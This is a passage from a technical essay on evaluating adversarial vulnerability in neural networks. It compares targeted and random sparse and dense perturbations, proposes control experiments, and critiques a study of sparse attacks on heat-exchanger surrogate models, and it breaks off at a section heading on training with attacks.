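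For dense noise, a linear model predicts that the most harmful of 2,048 random draws moves the margin about 3.4 times as far as a typical draw, and the most harmful of 700,000 about 4.8 times as far, whereas the best perturbation of an ImageNet picture moves it 388 times as far. Extra draws matter much more for very sparse perturbations. If changing one particular pixel out of 1,024 breaks the network whatever the new colour, 50 random single-pixel draws have a 5 percent chance of hitting it, and 710 have an even chance. The failure rate of single draws estimates the risk from a random fault, and the result of the best draw under the attack's budget estimates how much the attack gains by searching cleverly, so both are worth reporting.

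Experimenters usually assume the fourth premise, that the changed output is wrong for the changed input. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a task where they could check it. Their network classifies pictures of curves by whether the curve crosses itself. A program generates each curve from a list of parameters, so it can also compute the right answer after the parameters change. The network was 98.75 percent accurate after training on 66 million pictures. Attacking the pixels with an L2 size of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut its accuracy to 12.86 percent. Attacking the parameters, with the right answer recomputed each time, never cut it below 94.8 percent. Larger changes to the parameters more often made a curve gain or lose a crossing, so an experimenter who kept the old labels would have counted correct answers as errors.

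*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes a related theoretical distinction between failures under perturbations that preserve the correct label and failures that come from the classifier's limited expressive power.

The fourth premise is riskier for sparse perturbations than for dense ones, because sparse perturbations change a few inputs by a lot. If someone overwrites a velocity reading and the predicted flow changes, the new prediction may be correct for the altered reading. The plant's operators would still be misinformed, but the network would have made no error. To show that the network is wrong, the experimenter needs the right answer for the altered inputs, for example from a new run of the simulation that produced the training data.

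### The gap that dimension predicts

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion may mean very little, because a plain linear classifier passes the same test. In any linear model, including the line-drawing classifier that Fawzi and colleagues analysed in 2015, the best dense perturbation has √d times the typical effect of random noise. If the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, a sparse perturbation of the best 30 inputs still has about 16 times the effect of noise. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so the gap can't be evidence of a defect it picked up in training.

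Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a reason to think that almost every input to a trained network lies close to an error. They study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reaches that confidence. They then count the dimensions in which the samples vary, using the formula for the effective perturbation dimension with variances in place of sensitivities. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. They argue that such a set nearly fills the input space, so every image lies close to every class.

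The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the sampling method. Random noise already varies in every dimension, and a search that moves each sample only slightly preserves most of that variation. The result still suggests that almost any noise image is close to an image the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the sets had fewer dimensions. If this account is right, a successful attack usually reveals a property of the whole network rather than a flaw at a few inputs.

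The best reply is to measure how far the gap exceeds what dimension alone predicts. Fawzi and colleagues did this for dense perturbations in 2016, using semi-random attacks, and found almost no excess on average in the networks they tested. Results for individual images varied more. On the smallest images, with the attack limited to a hundredth of the dimensions (about eight directions), the ratio of the measured gap to the predicted one had a standard deviation of 0.34.

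The half-space formula of Ford and colleagues gives another baseline. In one of their examples, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.081, but the attack found one at 0.159, so a twofold discrepancy on one image is weak evidence of anything unusual.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) has a baseline that doesn't depend on the model. The inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere, and a theorem gives the largest possible average distance to the nearest error for each error rate. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, for example, that distance is at most about 0.10 for a model that errs on 1 percent of points. Three networks stayed close to this limit during training. Some appeared to exceed it slightly, partly because the attack didn't always find the nearest error. A weak attack overestimates the distance, which can hide vulnerability beyond what the error rate makes unavoidable.

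For sparse perturbations, the experimenter can calculate the excess in steps. In the cat example, random changes to 30 inputs with an L2 size of 2.74 typically move the margin by 0.049. Suppose an attack of the same size lowers the margin by 1.4, about 29 times as much. In any linear model, choosing the values of the changes well accounts for a factor of √30 ≈ 5.5. This leaves a factor of 5.2 for choosing which inputs to change. Random bell-curve weights would give 2.9, so the excess is 5.2/2.9 ≈ 1.8. In a linear model, this excess would mean that the 30 inputs account for about 26 percent of |w|² instead of 8 percent. In a trained network, some of it could also come from nonlinearity.

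This calculation requires the change in the margin, because success rates don't measure how much more the attack lowers the margin than random perturbations do. If the margin is 1.2 and random perturbations move it by 0.049, they will almost never succeed, while the attack will succeed whether it lowers the margin by 1.3 or by 13.

A vulnerability is structural in the weakest sense if the learned weights determine which perturbations do harm. Every trained linear classifier with small margins has such a vulnerability. The term is more informative if it means that a network's sensitivity is more concentrated than dimension predicts. A network that doesn't meet this stricter definition may still be as easy to attack as one that does.

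### A test protocol

A full test starts by comparing sparse adversarial, dense adversarial, sparse random and dense random perturbations. Three further controls separate the effect of choosing which inputs to change from the effect of choosing how to change them. The table gives each perturbation's typical effect on the margin of a linear model with 3,072 inputs, scaled so that dense random noise has an effect of 1. All perturbations have the same L2 size, and each sparse one changes 30 inputs.

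| Perturbation | Bell-curve weights | All weight on 30 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense noise | 1 | 1 |
| Dense attack | 55 | 55 |
| Random inputs, random values | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse attack | 16 | 55 |
| The attack's inputs, random values | 2.9 | 10 |
| Random inputs, values found by search | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The attack's values, shuffled to random inputs | 1 | 1 |

The table's columns differ in only two rows, and in both the perturbation uses the attack's inputs. Comparing the sparse attack with dense noise gives 16 or 55, and without the other rows it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the inputs.

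Shuffling the attack's own values is an especially good control because it preserves the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes, so nobody has to decide which measure is relevant. For colour images, whole pixels should move, so that the three channels stay together. Some changes won't fit in their new place. For example, a pixel at 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale can't rise by 0.5, and clipping the change would make the control smaller than the attack. If the attack replaces colours, moving the new colours instead of the differences avoids this, but the sizes then no longer match exactly. Vargas and Su ran the single-pixel version of this test by moving successful one-pixel changes to random places.

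Shuffling also breaks up any smooth pattern in a dense perturbation. A convolutional network may respond more strongly to smooth patterns than to speckle, wherever they are in the image. An experimenter can test for this by sliding the whole perturbation across the image, or by applying a perturbation that the attack found for a different image. If these work nearly as well as the original, the pattern matters more than the exact positions.

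The experimenter should repeat all this on many inputs and on several networks that differ only in their training seed, the number that sets the random starting weights. If the same inputs are vulnerable in every network, the cause probably lies in the data or the design. If the vulnerable inputs change with the seed, the vulnerabilities are accidents of a training run, and an attacker would have to find them again after every retraining. An untrained network of the same design is a useful extra control, since any concentration of sensitivity it shows can't come from learning. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), a study of networks with built-in noise, for example, runs each experiment on ten models with independent starting weights and generates new attacks and noise for each trial. Its plots show bootstrap 95 percent intervals, which come from recomputing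 a result on many random resamples of the data.

Random controls often produce no failures, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) for small p. This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if n draws produce no failures, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. That bound is 6 percent for 50 draws and about 4 in a million for 700,000. The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless here because it has zero width when there are no failures. The Wilson interval, which Roy and colleagues report for their attacks, doesn't have this problem.

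Noise draws on the same image are not independent evidence about other images. Suppose 100 images are tested with 50 draws each, and none fails. Without further assumptions, the upper bound on the average failure rate over all images is 3/100, or 3 percent, and only testing more images would lower it. Counting every draw separately would set n to 5,000 and give a bound of 0.06 percent, which could be far too low. If 2 percent of all images fail under nearly every draw, a sample of 100 still has a 13 percent chance of containing none of them.

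### Directional risk

The controls so far are either fully random or keep some part of the attack intact. Rossolini's *directional perturbation risk* fills in the range between uniform noise and the attack. Let v be the attack's direction, scaled to length 1, and r the attack's size. Each sample starts as a Gaussian vector ξ with mean κv and a standard deviation of 1 for every input. Rescaling it to size r gives the perturbation η:

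η = r × ξ/‖ξ‖

R(x; v, κ, r) = the probability that the network misclassifies x + η

At κ = 0, η is random noise with no preferred direction. As κ grows, η turns towards the attack and in the limit becomes the attack itself. With D inputs, the cosine of the angle between η and v is about κ/√(D + κ²). Rossolini suggests κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point. For ImageNet images this is about 20, which gives a cosine of about 0.05. This bias is mild, but the cosine is still about 20 times that of a typical random direction.

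Rossolini estimated the risk with 256 samples per image on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows some of his results for ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. FGSM takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps, here 20, and moves back within the limit when necessary. DN, Rossolini's own attack, averages the gradient over noisy perturbations near its current direction to favour high-risk directions.

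| Attack | Success of the attack | Risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ at which the risk reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 3.1% | 165 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD succeeds on essentially every image, but perturbations biased mildly towards its direction fool the network only about 3 percent of the time. This risk is more than four times as high for the directions found by FGSM, which is usually considered a weak attack and succeeds less often than PGD. Images with a high risk at κ = 5 were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence, so confidence may help to identify the inputs that noise can break.

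Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits extremely narrow regions around its direction, but the numbers don't quite support this. At κ = 165, the cosine is 0.39, or an angle of 67 degrees. A cone that wide takes up a negligible share of all directions in 150,528 dimensions, but it isn't narrow in the ordinary sense. At κ ≈ 20, only 5 percent of the perturbation's L2 length lies along the attack's direction. If the boundary is flat, such a perturbation should succeed only on images whose label would change after a small fraction of the attack.

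The L-infinity results also have the size mismatch described above, because rescaling Gaussian noise to the attack's largest change makes it much smaller in L2. Rossolini notes that his sampling is exactly uniform only for L2. With an L2 size of 2, where this problem doesn't arise, 20-step PGD again succeeds on practically every image. The risk at κ ≈ 20 is then 6.9 percent, about twice the L-infinity figure.

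Here too, the measured risk needs a baseline. The experimenter could move from the image along v and record the fraction t of the attack's length at which the label changes. If the boundary is flat, biased noise of equal L2 size should start to change the label roughly when κ/√(D + κ²) exceeds t. For t = 0.3, that κ is about 122. If the noise needs a much larger κ to change the label, the region around the attack is narrow.

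Directional risk doesn't carry over directly to sparse attacks, since adding Gaussian noise to a ten-pixel perturbation changes every pixel. A sparse version could always change exactly ten pixels and replace κ with two probabilities, a and b. Each of the attack's pixels keeps its position with probability a and otherwise moves to a random unused position. It keeps the colour the attack gave it with probability b and otherwise gets a random one from the same allowed set. Setting both probabilities to 1 gives the attack, and setting both to 0 gives the random sparse control. Varying only a tests how much the attack depends on which pixels it changes, and varying only b tests how much it depends on their colours.

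The baseline for this version is the sum of the separate pixel effects. Suppose each of an attack's ten pixels lowers a margin of 1.2 by 0.16, and pixels elsewhere have no effect. The network errs if at least eight of the ten stay in place, so the risk is 93 percent at a = 0.9 and 5 percent at a = 0.5. A steep fall is therefore normal for an attack that only just succeeds. If the measured risk fell much faster than this baseline, the attack would depend on a particular combination of pixels.

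### Brain-response models and connectivity graphs

Two neuroscience studies compared targeted and random changes and got opposite results. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) examines models that predict how strongly parts of the human visual system respond to a picture. Each model runs the picture through a trained image network, then predicts the response from the network's internal activity using a linear formula fitted to brain scans. The study covers 14 standard networks and three brain regions, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and places respectively.

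The attacks had an L2 size of 5, or about three brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. A pilot experiment had found that people could not perceive changes of this size. In one example, a barely visible change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of the face region to the far end of its range. Shuffled noise of equal strength had little or no effect.

The shuffled noise is a well-matched control, but a linear model with 150,528 inputs would also react strongly to an attack of this size and hardly at all to the noise. The other results are better evidence that the weakness depends on what each network has learned. Models that predicted brain responses about equally well differed widely in how far an attack could move their predictions, and the predictions of networks trained to resist attacks moved much less. Perturbations made for one standard network had little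 effect on the others, even though all the models fit the same brain data, so the sensitive directions seem to come from the image networks rather than the brain.

Perturbations made for attack-trained networks transferred better, especially to other attack-trained networks, but those networks all share one architecture, which may explain some of the overlap. The fourth premise is also still open. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that an invisible change does not alter the brain's response, and say their predictions need testing in new experiments.

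Roy and Saifuddin (2026; not the Roy of the heat-exchanger study), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, asked whether language models use the clinically relevant parts of a description of a person's brain connectivity. Six models judged whether each of 768 people had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each description listed the person's 20 most connected brain regions, or hubs. Roy and Saifuddin replaced 5 or 10 of these with less connected regions, using either targeted or random replacements. The targeted replacements involved only three brain networks that earlier research links to ADHD, while the random ones could involve any region.

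Six models, three prompt formats and two numbers of replacements gave 36 comparisons of targeted with random changes, and only 5 showed a significant difference. If there were no real differences, a 5 percent threshold would produce about two significant results by chance. The probability of five or more would be about 3 percent if the comparisons were independent, but they share the same people and models. The results are at most weak evidence of a difference in a few settings.

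The significance test, McNemar's test, can also miss changes that cancel out, because it measures only whether diagnoses are right more often under one condition than the other. If the targeted replacements changed 300 diagnoses, half for the better and half for the worse, and the random ones changed none, the test would find no difference. The share of changed diagnoses is more informative here. It reached 74 percent for the model Qwen3 and never exceeded 14 percent for Qwen2.5, which labelled almost everyone healthy in other tests. Replacing 10 hubs instead of 5 didn't consistently change more diagnoses.

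For a model like Qwen3, this looks more like general sensitivity than a structural vulnerability at the clinically relevant hubs, though it doesn't rule out a vulnerability elsewhere. Roy and Saifuddin used medical knowledge to choose the targeted regions and didn't search for the changes that affect the models most, so their targeted condition is not an attack in the sense used here. A search over the same replacements might have found a few that affect the models far more than random ones. Two of the six models also ran with their providers' default sampling settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. Some of those models' changed diagnoses may therefore come from sampling rather than from changes to the hubs, and running the unchanged description twice would show how often sampling alone changes the diagnosis.

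## A test case: neural surrogates of a heat exchanger

Roy and colleagues ran sparse attacks on four heat-exchanger networks, compared the results with those of a sparse random control, and concluded that the vulnerabilities are structural. They published enough detail to check that conclusion against the four premises.

The networks are surrogates, fast approximations of a simulation that takes 45 to 90 minutes per case on a 16-core processor. The data consist of 1,236 simulations for training and 310 for testing. The inlet velocity varies between 4 and 5 metres per second and the inlet temperature between 263 and 323 kelvin. The heat flux along the wall always follows half a sine wave, close to zero at both ends. Only its height varies, so the 102 inputs contain just three independent quantities.

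All four networks encode the two inlet values separately from the 100 flux values. MIMONet joins the encodings end to end, while NOMAD adds them and multiplies the result by an encoding of the point where it predicts the flow. S-DeepONet uses the recurrent encoder that reads the flux values in order. POD-DeepONet builds each field from 32 fixed patterns, so the network only predicts how much of each pattern to use. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) extracts these patterns from the training simulations.

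The attack uses differential evolution, like the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues. Each candidate replaces 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs with values within one standard deviation of the training average. An attack succeeds if the change in the predicted fields, relative to the L2 norm of the original prediction, exceeds a threshold. The random control changes the same number of inputs and draws their values uniformly from the same range, with 50 trials per case.

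The table gives success rates in percent at the 30 percent threshold, with the attack first and the random control second.

| Network | Effective dimension | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 24.5 / 0.6 | 25.2 / 1.9 | 28.4 / 3.9 | 29.6 / 8.7 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 17.1 / 0.3 | 94.5 / 1.0 | 100 / 3.9 | 100 / 8.7 |
| NOMAD | 31.32 | 8.6 / 0.0 | 22.6 / 0.0 | 47.7 / 0.6 | 62.3 / 1.6 |
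| MIMONet | 31.93 | 9.4 / 0.3 | 13.1 / 0.3 | 22.6 / 0.3 | 36.1 / 0.6 |

Attack success depends heavily on the threshold. At a 10 percent threshold, single-input attacks succeeded on 87 percent of cases for NOMAD and on all cases for the other three networks. At 40 percent, no single-input attack succeeded, and even with ten inputs, attacks succeeded only against S-DeepONet (99.0 percent of cases) and NOMAD (17.1 percent).

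The gap between the success rates of the attack and the random control also varies. The rates are 94.5 and 1.0 percent for S-DeepONet with three inputs, but 29.6 and 8.7 percent for POD-DeepONet with ten inputs, a ratio of only about three. Roy and colleagues describe the random success rates as "near-zero", which does not fit the 8.7 percent for POD-DeepONet.

The paper also states that every configuration used all 310 test cases, but some of its confidence intervals are too wide for that. Solving the Wilson formula for the sample size gives about 100 cases for MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet with ten inputs, and 76 for S-DeepONet with five. The rates for S-DeepONet are high even if the smaller sample size is correct, but the difference between 36.1 percent for MIMONet and 29.6 percent for POD-DeepONet could easily be due to chance.

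### Fifty draws against thousands

Differential evolution had a far larger search budget than the random control. With one input, it kept a population of 40 candidates for up to 150 generations, which allowed about 6,000 evaluations of the network. With ten inputs, the population was 400 and the limit was about 60,000 evaluations. The control had 50 evaluations in every configuration.

A random success rate of 1.0 percent could be a share of cases or a share of draws. All the random rates correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 310 (1.0 percent is 3 cases and 8.7 percent is 27), which suggests that a case counts if any of its 50 trials succeeds. The average errors confirm this. POD-DeepONet responds to practically one input, so a single-input draw has about a 1 in 102 chance of having much effect. Yet the reported average error for these draws is 4.9 percent. If that were an average over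 all draws, the few that hit the sensitive input would need errors of about 500 percent, while the attack never exceeded 37 percent. The reported figure is plausible if it is the average of each case's largest error in 50 draws. Fifty draws have a 39 percent chance of hitting the sensitive input at least once, and an average error of 13 percent in those cases would give 4.9 percent overall.

A single random fault is therefore even less likely to do harm than the table suggests. For S-DeepONet with three inputs, as few as 3 of the 15,500 random draws may have succeeded. But the control is much too weak for comparing search methods.

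Roy and colleagues did not test equal budgets, but their settings allow a rough estimate. With 6,000 single-input draws, random search would change each input about 59 times, and the best of those values would on average lie within about 0.03 standard deviations of the permitted limit. For MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet, every successful single-input attack changed one of the two inlet values, so random search would probably come within about one percentage point of the attack's success rate. The large ratios reported for one input therefore mostly reflect the difference in budget. The same is true of POD-DeepONet with ten inputs, where 60,000 draws would change the sensitive input about 5,900 times.

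The estimate for S-DeepONet with three inputs is much less certain. If every case had the same small chance of failing per draw, a rate of 1.0 percent after 50 draws would grow to 97 percent after the attack's 18,000 evaluations. If three cases were unusually fragile and the rest immune, it would stay at 1.0 percent. The control result fits both possibilities. The control also probably never tested the combination that the attack favoured, the last three flux readings. There are 171,700 ways to choose three inputs from 102, so the 15,500 draws had only about a 9 percent chance of including that combination.

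The attack, differential evolution, isn't always the strongest available. In a separate comparison on NOMAD with ten inputs, it succeeded in 66 percent of cases, while the gradient-based attack PGD succeeded in 82 percent. On S-DeepONet with three inputs, differential evolution succeeded in 94 percent of cases and PGD in 6 percent. The success rates in the table are therefore lower bounds.

The study did not test dense noise as a control. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on networks that were built differently but trained on the same number of simulations of the same kind of heat exchanger. Gaussian noise of half a standard deviation on every input has an L2 size of about 5.0, almost twice the size of the largest possible change to the inlet velocity. It raised the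 error of their MIMONet from 0.95 to roughly 1.1 percent, a relative increase of about 14 percent. This increase is surprisingly small, because such noise typically changes the inlet velocity by 3 percent, and a network that responded correctly to the false velocity would already be wrong about the original flow by around 3 percent. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the result is weak evidence about dense noise.

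### Whether the changed predictions are wrong

Roy and colleagues measure how far an attack moves the network's prediction from its prediction for the original inputs. They do not report running the solver on the changed inputs, so their experiments show how much the predictions change but not how much of that change is error.

For most of the single-input attacks, the new prediction is probably close to correct for the changed input. On MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet, successful attacks changed an inlet value, almost certainly the velocity. POD-DeepONet depends on practically one input, and it couldn't reach an error of 1.5 percent without using the velocity, which varies by about 10 percent either way. The attack can set the velocity anywhere between 4.25 and 4.77 metres per second and changes nothing else. The result is an ordinary operating condition like those the networks were trained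 on, where their average test errors are 1.3 to 1.5 percent. A network given a velocity of 4.77 should return roughly the right flow for 4.77, which is very different from the right flow for 4.1.

The size of the changes supports this reading. If the successful attacks are those on the cases with the slowest inlet flow, and they raise that flow to the limit, the reported success rates imply that the inlet velocity rises by 15 to 18 percent on average. In the successful attacks on these three networks, two of the three velocity components changed by 15 to 17 percent, about as much as expected if the whole flow speeds up in proportion.

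The third velocity component changed by 35 to 47 percent and the pressure by 63 to 73 percent. These figures are hard to interpret. Pressure in the training data ranges from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, a difference of only 4 percent, so a change of 73 percent must refer to a rescaled pressure, perhaps the scale from −1 to 1 that the networks use in training. On such a scale, the percentage depends on where zero is, and so does whether an attack passes the 30 percent threshold.

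These predictions may still contain some real error. If all three networks predicted the correct flow for the new velocity and their outputs were scaled the same way, their success rates should be closer together than 8.6 and 24.5 percent. Different scaling could explain the gap, so only running the solver at the new velocity can show whether the predictions are wrong.

Kobayashi and colleagues did run the solver on new inputs, for a different purpose. In 50 extra simulations they set the velocity, temperature and flux height about 15 percent outside the training ranges. Their MIMONet's error on these cases averaged 1.75 percent and reached 3.8 percent at worst. So at least one network of this kind stays close to the solver at inlet values far beyond any that the attack may use.

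A later paper on defences, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), does compare each attacked prediction with the solver's answer for the changed input, but it does so for Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of flow. It argues that the true solution barely changes under a small perturbation because the solution depends continuously on the inputs. But continuity doesn't limit how much a perturbation of fixed size can change the solution, and raising the inlet velocity by 17 percent isn't a small perturbation.

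This also changes the meaning of the study's most alarming result, that every successful single-input attack passed a standard anomaly check. The check flags outputs more than three standard deviations from those on the clean test set. If the attacked network returns the right flow for an ordinary velocity, no check of the output alone could flag it. With three inputs, 28.2 percent of the successful attacks on POD-DeepONet passed, 8.8 percent on MIMONet, and none on NOMAD or S-DeepONet. The successful three-input attacks on S-DeepONet, all of which the check caught, are the ones most likely to have caused real errors.

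### Concentration, magnitude and the output cap

Roy and colleagues explain the differences between the networks by two factors. To first order, and if different inputs affect the output in perpendicular patterns, the relative change under the best attack on k inputs is

relative change = M × ρ(k)

The magnitude M is the permitted change per input times √(Σs_i²), divided by the L2 norm of the prediction. The concentration ρ(k) is the share of the best dense attack's effect that an attack on the best k inputs achieves, and ρ(1) is at least 1/√d_eff.

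They measure magnitude by average sensitivity per input, which is 0.0003 for POD-DeepONet, 0.0008 for S-DeepONet, 0.0022 for NOMAD and 0.0023 for MIMONet. In their account, POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is extremely concentrated, but the network responds too weakly for attacks to have much effect. MIMONet and NOMAD respond strongly but spread their sensitivity over about 32 inputs. S-DeepONet is the most vulnerable because its sensitivity is both fairly concentrated and moderate in magnitude.

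But M depends on √(Σs_i²), and the average sensitivity is a poor substitute for it. The definition of d_eff implies that √(Σs_i²) equals 102 times the average sensitivity, divided by √d_eff. This gives about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.039 for S-DeepONet, 0.040 for NOMAD and 0.042 for MIMONet. These values are approximate because the published averages are rounded, but they differ by far less than the factor of eight between the averages. POD-DeepONet has a low average because 101 of its inputs have almost no effect on its output. The sensitivity of the remaining input is about 0.030, which is not low compared with that of any single input of the other networks.

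MIMONet's d_eff of 32 doesn't show that its sensitivity is spread out, either. If the inlet velocity had a sensitivity of 0.037 and the other 101 inputs 0.002 each, d_eff would still be about 32, and the average sensitivity would be almost the same as reported. A single-input attack would then achieve 88 percent of the dense attack's effect, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 18 percent. These sensitivities are hypothetical, but they would explain why every successful single-input attack on MIMONet changed an inlet value.

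The formula also assumes that every input can move equally far. In the experiment, an average inlet velocity can move by only one standard deviation, while a flux reading near either end of the wall starts so low that it can move by up to three. This extra room may partly explain why attacks on MIMONet and NOMAD often changed readings at both ends of the wall.

The success rate of attacks on POD-DeepONet rises only from 24.5 percent with one input to 29.6 percent with ten. Roy and colleagues attribute this plateau to the network's output, which can only combine 32 patterns per field. They say this limits the damage, and they recommend similar output constraints as a defence.

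They offer a proof, but the bound they derive depends on how strongly the pattern coefficients respond to the inputs, not on the number of patterns. Restricting the output to 32 patterns limits its shape but not its size, since multiplying every coefficient by ten gives an error of 900 percent without using a new pattern. The 32 patterns also capture at least 99.5 percent of the variation in the training fields, so they can represent the flow at any velocity in the training range.

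A simpler explanation is that POD-DeepONet's output hardly depends on the flux readings, so the attacker has nothing useful to change after the velocity. Its sensitivities to flux are around a trillionth of those to the inlet values, and the attack chose flux readings almost at random. The largest error was 37.0 percent on POD-DeepONet and 38.3 percent on MIMONet, which has no such restriction on its output. Giving S-DeepONet the same 32-pattern output and repeating the attack would test whether the restriction protects a network.

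### The last heat-flux readings

S-DeepONet's dependence on the last few flux readings is the best candidate for a real structural vulnerability. Three-input attacks on this model succeeded in 94.5 percent of cases. About half of the successful three-input attacks, counted over all thresholds, changed only flux readings, and these moved the prediction by 43 percent on average. The changes clustered at the last three positions. Among the flux inputs, the correlation between an input's sensitivity and how often the attack chose it was 0.99, compared with 0.50 for MIMONet and 0.57 for NOMAD.

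These predictions are probably wrong, although Roy and colleagues did not check them against the solver. POD-DeepONet predicts the flow with an error of 1.5 percent while ignoring the flux readings, so flux can have only a very small influence on pressure and velocity over the range of heating in the data. Writing the largest permitted value into the last three readings adds only about 4 percent to the average total heat, less than the variation between training cases. A spike at the end of the wall could affect the flow differently from a taller sine wave, but it seems unlikely to change the whole field by 43 percent.

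The encoder's design is a plausible cause, since it can give the last readings more influence than the earlier ones. During training, the flux always fell smoothly to zero at the end of the wall, so the network never had to learn the correct response to a high value there, and training would not have corrected an extreme response.

The same fact makes the attack easier to notice than the study suggests. With the usual even spacing, flux at the last three positions stays below about 1,400 watts per square metre in the training data, and the attack inserts values of at least 6,285. A profile with a spike at the end lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs, because a weighted average of half sine waves is another half sine wave. Roy and colleagues argue instead that all altered inputs stay within the hull. Comparing each reading with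 its neighbours would probably reveal the spike, and this check could also help against sensor faults.

It remains unclear whether the weakness comes from S-DeepONet's design or from one particular training run. The study repeated the search with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of the success rates between seeds was at most 2.8 percentage points. The search is therefore reliable, but a retrained S-DeepONet might not have the same weak inputs. Attacks on S-DeepONet succeeded on the other networks only 2 to 6 percent of the time, which is consistent with either explanation. Training several copies, some of which read the flux values in reverse order, would help settle the question. If the sensitive readings moved to the other end of the wall in every reversed copy, the encoder would be responsible.

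Roy and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to network design and therefore expect similar ones in other applications, but one heat exchanger is weak evidence for that. *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (2026) found that failure patterns in scientific AI differ between domains, so a recurrent encoder might behave quite differently on data whose final readings vary.

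### What the impossibility theorem implies

Roy and colleagues also state a theorem that a network matching the real system's outputs and slopes inherits the system's maximum sensitivity. They present it as an impossibility result and conclude that accurate approximation inherently implies adversarial vulnerability.

However, the theorem concerns the change in the prediction, so ordinary sensitivity to an important input counts as vulnerability. The real system satisfies the theorem too. A perfect solver has no approximation error, but it is vulnerable by this definition because its answer changes a great deal when someone enters a different inlet velocity. It would be less vulnerable if it ignored the velocity, although its answers would then be wrong.

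A corrupted velocity sensor is still dangerous because any accurate model, however robust its design, will give the operator the wrong flow from a false reading. The remedy is to protect the sensor or install a second one.

The theorem gives a minimum sensitivity that an accurate network must have, but it doesn't explain why S-DeepONet appears to be far more sensitive than that at the end of the wall. A better measure of a network's vulnerability is the difference between its prediction and the solver's answer for the same changed inputs. For S-DeepONet, twenty such solver runs would take 15 to 30 hours on a 16-core processor.

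## What training on noise or on attacks protects against

The most direct way to defend a network against one kind of perturbation is to train it on that kind. The training perturbations can be random or chosen by an attack, and they can be sparse or dense. Training that fully stops an attack also stops random perturbations under the same limits. For example, if no change to 20 pixels makes the network err, no random change to 20 pixels will. But training on random perturbations may leave the network vulnerable to attacks, and training on dense attacks may leave it vulnerable to sparse ones.

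### Random noise

To train on noise, the programmer adds a fresh random perturbation to each image every time the network sees it, and keeps the correct label. For a linear model that predicts w·x and learns by minimising squared error, the effect is easy to calculate. If y is the right answer and the noise has L2 size e, the average squared error is

(w·x − y)² + e²|w|²/d

The second term is the mean squared effect of random noise, and it pushes the model towards smaller weights. It is the same whether the noise changes 30 inputs or all 3,072, so sparse and dense training noise have the same effect on average. Because the term depends only on |w|, it does not push the model to spread its sensitivity over many inputs. Noise training therefore protects a linear model against attacks only by shrinking the weights overall.

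Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4. It averaged 67.5 percent accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise, compared with 40.3 percent for an ordinary network. Noise training also made networks moderately more resistant to dense attacks, though training on attacks helped more.

The protection was narrow, however. Noise training lowered accuracy from 60.0 to 54.0 percent in simulated fog and from 45.2 to 39.0 percent on pictures with altered contrast. The gain against noise nearly vanished when the noisy pictures were saved as JPEG files, with accuracy rising only from 36.6 to 40.3 percent. The compression changes the noise in ways that are hard to see, so the network had apparently learned to handle one specific kind of noise.

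Training on noise doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 correctly classified 99.9 percent of noisy training images but only 77.5 percent of noisy test images. By the half-space formula, an image that is misclassified in 1 percent of random draws at this noise level has an error about 0.35 away, within the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

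Noise can also be added to a network's internal activity. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* tests whether giving this noise a structure helps. The researchers measured how attacks on the image change the activity of an early layer in a small clothing classifier. They then added random noise with the same variances and correlations to that layer, and retrained the later layers on unaltered images. Under AutoPGD, a dense attack, at strength 0.16, accuracy was 33 percent with this noise and 0 percent without any. With the same total variance, noise that kept each unit's variance but not the correlations gave 8 percent, and equal noise on every unit gave 4 percent.

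The noise's structure doesn't have to come from attacks. At a strength of 0.18, noise modelled on the layer's response to Gaussian noise in the image gave 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for noise modelled on its response to AutoPGD. The structure probably helps by capturing which internal directions the early layers amplify, and random perturbations reveal those directions too.

These results may somewhat overstate the protection from built-in noise. The noise makes scores and gradients vary between evaluations, which can make an attack's progress harder to measure, and an attack that averages over many evaluations might do more damage. Training on attacks still worked better than built-in noise, with 74 percent accuracy versus 57 percent under PGD at a strength of 0.1. The attacks in the study could change every pixel, so the results provide no evidence about sparse attacks.

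### Attacks in training and the choice of size measure

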